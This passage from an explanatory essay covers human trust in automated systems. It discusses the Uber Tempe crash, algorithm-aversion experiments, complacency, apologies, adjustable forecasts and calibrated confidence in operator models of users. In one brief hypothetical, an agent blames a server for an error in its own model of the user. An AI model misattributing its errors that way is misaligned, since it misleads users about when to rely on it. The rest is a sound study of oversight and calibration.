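| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

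Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the classification also switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. These changes were evidence that the software couldn't reliably identify what it was detecting. A system that tracked its own confidence could have slowed down, but this one treated her as a new object after each change.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay also gave the safety driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began, so she had to notice the danger herself. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot tells the person what it plans to do before it waits.

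After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to lessen an impact. The car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. She looked up about one second before it. The designers had therefore assumed a much more reliable operator than the one in the car. The opposite error is to underestimate a reliable operator, which leads a system to override them.

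Uber could have discovered this from the camera that recorded the driver, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and notice its failures less often when failures are rare. A person's error rate can therefore rise as the system improves, so a developer can't measure it once and assume it will stay the same.

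The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their growing inattention, as well as the pedestrian's unsafe crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Without any action by the driver, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

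After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks and to keep the record of an object's movement when its classification changed. It gradually removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. It also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

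## What failed predictions do to trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability justifies. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output where it is often wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is better than the alternative. The safety driver in the Tempe crash over-relied on the car, having stopped watching it when it still needed supervision.

Suppose a coding agent correctly predicts its user's wishes about cache files 99% of the time and about databases 70% of the time. If she lets it handle both without asking her, she relies on it too much for databases. But she would rely on it too little for cache files if she withdrew both permissions after it wrongly deleted one database.

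### Abandoning a forecaster that is still better

The best-known experiments on under-reliance are the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), in which 2,367 participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. They forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw how accurate the model's practice forecasts were, some saw how accurate the human's were, and others saw both or neither. The human forecaster was the participant in four of the studies and a stranger in the fifth.

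The human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about states. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. They were still less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen it perform. The published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.12 to 0.38 between seeing both forecasters' results and betting on the human. Among people who saw the model win, the effect was smaller, but it was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

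This pattern is called algorithm aversion. People who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, so the aversion did not come from a general dislike of algorithms. In the first study, seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, but seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

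Some loss of confidence was reasonable. People who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right. The mistake was switching to the human, who was a worse forecaster. Even among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, so a survey of trust would have missed part of the change in reliance.

### Later results and a dispute

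People sometimes use an AI less after it makes errors because they have lowered their estimate of its reliability, not because they are averse to it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI tool turn prompts into diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The more errors they saw, the less they would pay to use the tool, as calibrated users should.

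Researchers disagree about whether people are harsher on algorithms than on other people. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, take it as established that people judge algorithms more harshly for identical mistakes, and study how this depends on what people consider conventional. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, report four experiments which suggest that the reaction depends on the kind of mistake instead. People avoided an algorithm more after a mistake that anyone could recognise than after one that was equally wrong but harder to spot. Two of the experiments, including one about a language model's reasoning, also had a human adviser, and people avoided the human in much the same way.

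The order of successes and failures also matters. Ortner studied people who received algorithmic advice while playing rock-paper-scissors. They tended to underuse the advice after early errors and to rely on it increasingly after early successes. Two users whose agents each make one mistake in 20 actions could therefore form different habits if only one sees the mistake on the first day.

### When the wrong prediction is about you

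In most of these experiments, people judged forecasts about students, states or an opponent's next move. An operator model makes forecasts about the user herself, which may change how she reacts. She can usually tell at once when such a forecast is wrong, whereas she would need the records to find out that a model had misjudged a student. If obvious mistakes reduce trust the most, mistakes about her should be especially damaging. She may also resent a model for presuming to know what she will do.

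A person may be more forgiving of a wrong forecast about herself if she knows that she changed her mind, as the researchers in *DRACULA* often did over five months. A direct test would show people two equally wrong forecasts, one about themselves and one about a stranger, and measure how much they relied on the system afterwards.

After a wrong guess, a user can switch the feature off, check it more often or adapt to it. Evidence on ordinary AI errors gives some idea of how common these reactions might be. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's comments on three kinds of chatbot error. In 17.5% of responses to hallucinations (invented answers presented as fact), people expressed distrust. In 20.1% they made their trust depend on future performance, and in 15.5% they expected to change how they used AI. For other factual errors, the figures were 9.2%, 11.8% and 8.7%. These are stated intentions,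 and people may not act on them.

Users can hide an agent's poor predictions from its developer by adapting to them. In the *Overcooked* experiment, people paired with self-play agents learned to work around the agents' habits. Similarly, a user might move important folders out of a coding agent's reach before it starts work. She would then refuse its actions less often, and to a developer reading the log, the agent would seem to have learned to predict her.

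### Complacency after a run of successes

A system that is usually right creates the opposite risk. If an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, independently, it completes an average of 99 correct actions before its first mistake. There is a 37% chance that its first 100 actions are all correct, and a 13% chance that its first 200 are. A user who checks every action spends nearly all of that effort on actions that were correct.

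More mistakes can get through with a better agent if its user becomes less attentive. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 actions and its user catches eight, so two get through. After an update, it makes only four mistakes in the same number of actions, but the user has become so used to correct work that she catches only one, so three get through.

Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline, stopping fewer dangerous commands later in a session. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that tracks a system's trustworthiness and a person's trust in it over time, and finds that people more often missed a decline in the system's trustworthiness than adjusted to it. A user who has stopped looking closely may therefore miss the small errors that would have led her to expect a large one.

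### How well people predict the AI

To know how much to rely on an agent, an operator also has to predict what it will do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how well 300 Americans could do this. Participants first made nine decisions about risk, delayed payment, sharing and strategy, with real money at stake. They then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot would make for a human user in each of those problems and in one new one. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but participants were not told which model it was.

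| Decision | People's average choice | People's average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance to triple them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

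The predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. He and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means the average prediction matches the human average and 1 means it matches the AI's. For cooperation, the average prediction was 6.2 points from the human average and 41.1 from the AI's, which gives 6.2 / (6.2 + 41.1), or 0.13. Scores across the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

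Participants also expected the AI to share their personal tastes. For each extra token someone bet in the first problem, their prediction of the AI's bet was 0.37 tokens higher on average. Generous people predicted more generosity from the AI in the new problem, which they had not faced themselves, so they were not simply repeating earlier answers. He and colleagues found no evidence that participants with more experience of generative AI predicted it better.

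GPT-4o had no information about the individual user and answered without written reasoning. A newer assistant with a record of the user's decisions might make choices closer to the user's own. But users would still need to know where it differs from them, and they can't learn that from an overall impression that it "thinks like me".

He and colleagues also show in a theoretical model that this mistake leads people to delegate too much, and that a better AI can then leave them worse off. Suppose a user has no time to work out the right budget for a project. Her own quick guess would be $10 off, and the agent's choice would be $21 off. She believes the agent's error is half its real size, or $10.50, so she uses her own guess. An update then cuts the agent's error to $19. She now expects an error of $9.50 and delegates, so the budget is $19 off instead of $10.

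### What apologies and explanations repair

An attempt to repair trust after a failed prediction restores accurate reliance only if it leads people to use the system more where it is reliable and less where it isn't. An apology contains no information about which future predictions will be right, so it can lead people to rely on the system again without helping them judge when they should.

Apologies have a moderate measured effect on lost trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot failed at a task and then apologised with a sad face. Students regained 44% of their lost trust when the task was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. The recovery had more to do with how the robot communicated than with its competence. Because the study followed the same students from one stage to the next, some of the recovery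 may have been due to time rather than the apology.

Verbal attempts to repair trust also work less well when failures continue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations over several failures, and none fully restored trust. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. An agent that promises never to misjudge its user again therefore risks a larger loss of trust if it does.

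An explanation can inform the user or mislead her. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the explanation that blamed external factors repaired trust best. If an agent blamed the server for an error in its own model of the user, she might trust it again and run into the same error.

In two other studies, explanations did little to help people rely on a system accurately. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to forecast bike rentals and showed some of them how a statistical model used the weather and time of day. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of people who saw its logic used it, compared with 60.2% of the others, not a significant difference. In *CRiDiT*, explanations given when people already trusted the system too much raised their trust further in three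 of four cases. This is a tiny sample, but it shows how an explanation can make calibration worse.

### What a little control repairs

Letting people change the output has a larger effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey again asked people to choose between a model's forecasts and their own. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one slightly. Bohlen and colleagues repeated the comparison with bike rentals.

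| Forecasting task | Chose the model if they couldn't change it | Chose the model if they could adjust it slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Student test scores, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% |
| Student test scores, online | 47% | 70% |
| Bike rentals, online | 51% | 74% |

How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In the online test-score experiment, 71% of participants chose the model when they could move a forecast by 10 percentiles, and 68% did when they could move it by only two. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a change of two could correct very little. People seem to have responded more to having some control than to being able to fix errors.

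People who could adjust a model's forecasts remained more willing to use it after learning how wrong the forecasts had been. In another experiment, 818 people used the model for one round and then chose a method for the next. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Only those who couldn't adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied after seeing the errors.

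Control also improved accuracy, mostly because more people used the model. For bike rentals, the average error was 128 bikes without control and 110 with slight control, compared with about 80 for the model alone. Greater use nearly always helped because the models in these experiments all forecast better than most participants. The experiments don't show whether a little control would also lead people to use a model that is worse than their own judgement.

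An operator model differs from these models because the user often knows things about her own wishes that the system does not. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which supply-chain experts reduced forecast errors when they made large adjustments but not when they made small ones. A user who knows that a folder holds the only copy of a result needs to be able to reject the agent's forecast completely. Letting her adjust it only slightly might make her more comfortable without correcting the error.

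### Making trust more accurate

The most direct way to repair trust is to fix the system and let people see the improvement. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which people ended up trusting robots more than they had at the start after the robots demonstrated an improvement. A real improvement also makes people's reliance on the system more accurate. In *CRiDiT*, corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, and the system's trustworthiness rose each time.

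An agent that still makes errors can help its user decide which predictions to check by stating its confidence in each one, which an apology after each error wouldn't do. Suppose an agent makes 100 predictions about its user. It gives 80 of them a 95% chance of being right and the other 20 a 60% chance, and it is well calibrated. On average, four of the first group and eight of the second are wrong. If she checks only the 20 uncertain predictions, she can catch eight of the 12 errors with a fifth of the work.

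There is little evidence that people use stated confidence this well. *CRiDiT* recorded only two cases in which the system communicated its uncertainty, too few to support a conclusion. The method also depends on the agent's calibration. If the predictions it marks as 95% certain are right only 70% of the time, the user will skip checks she needs.
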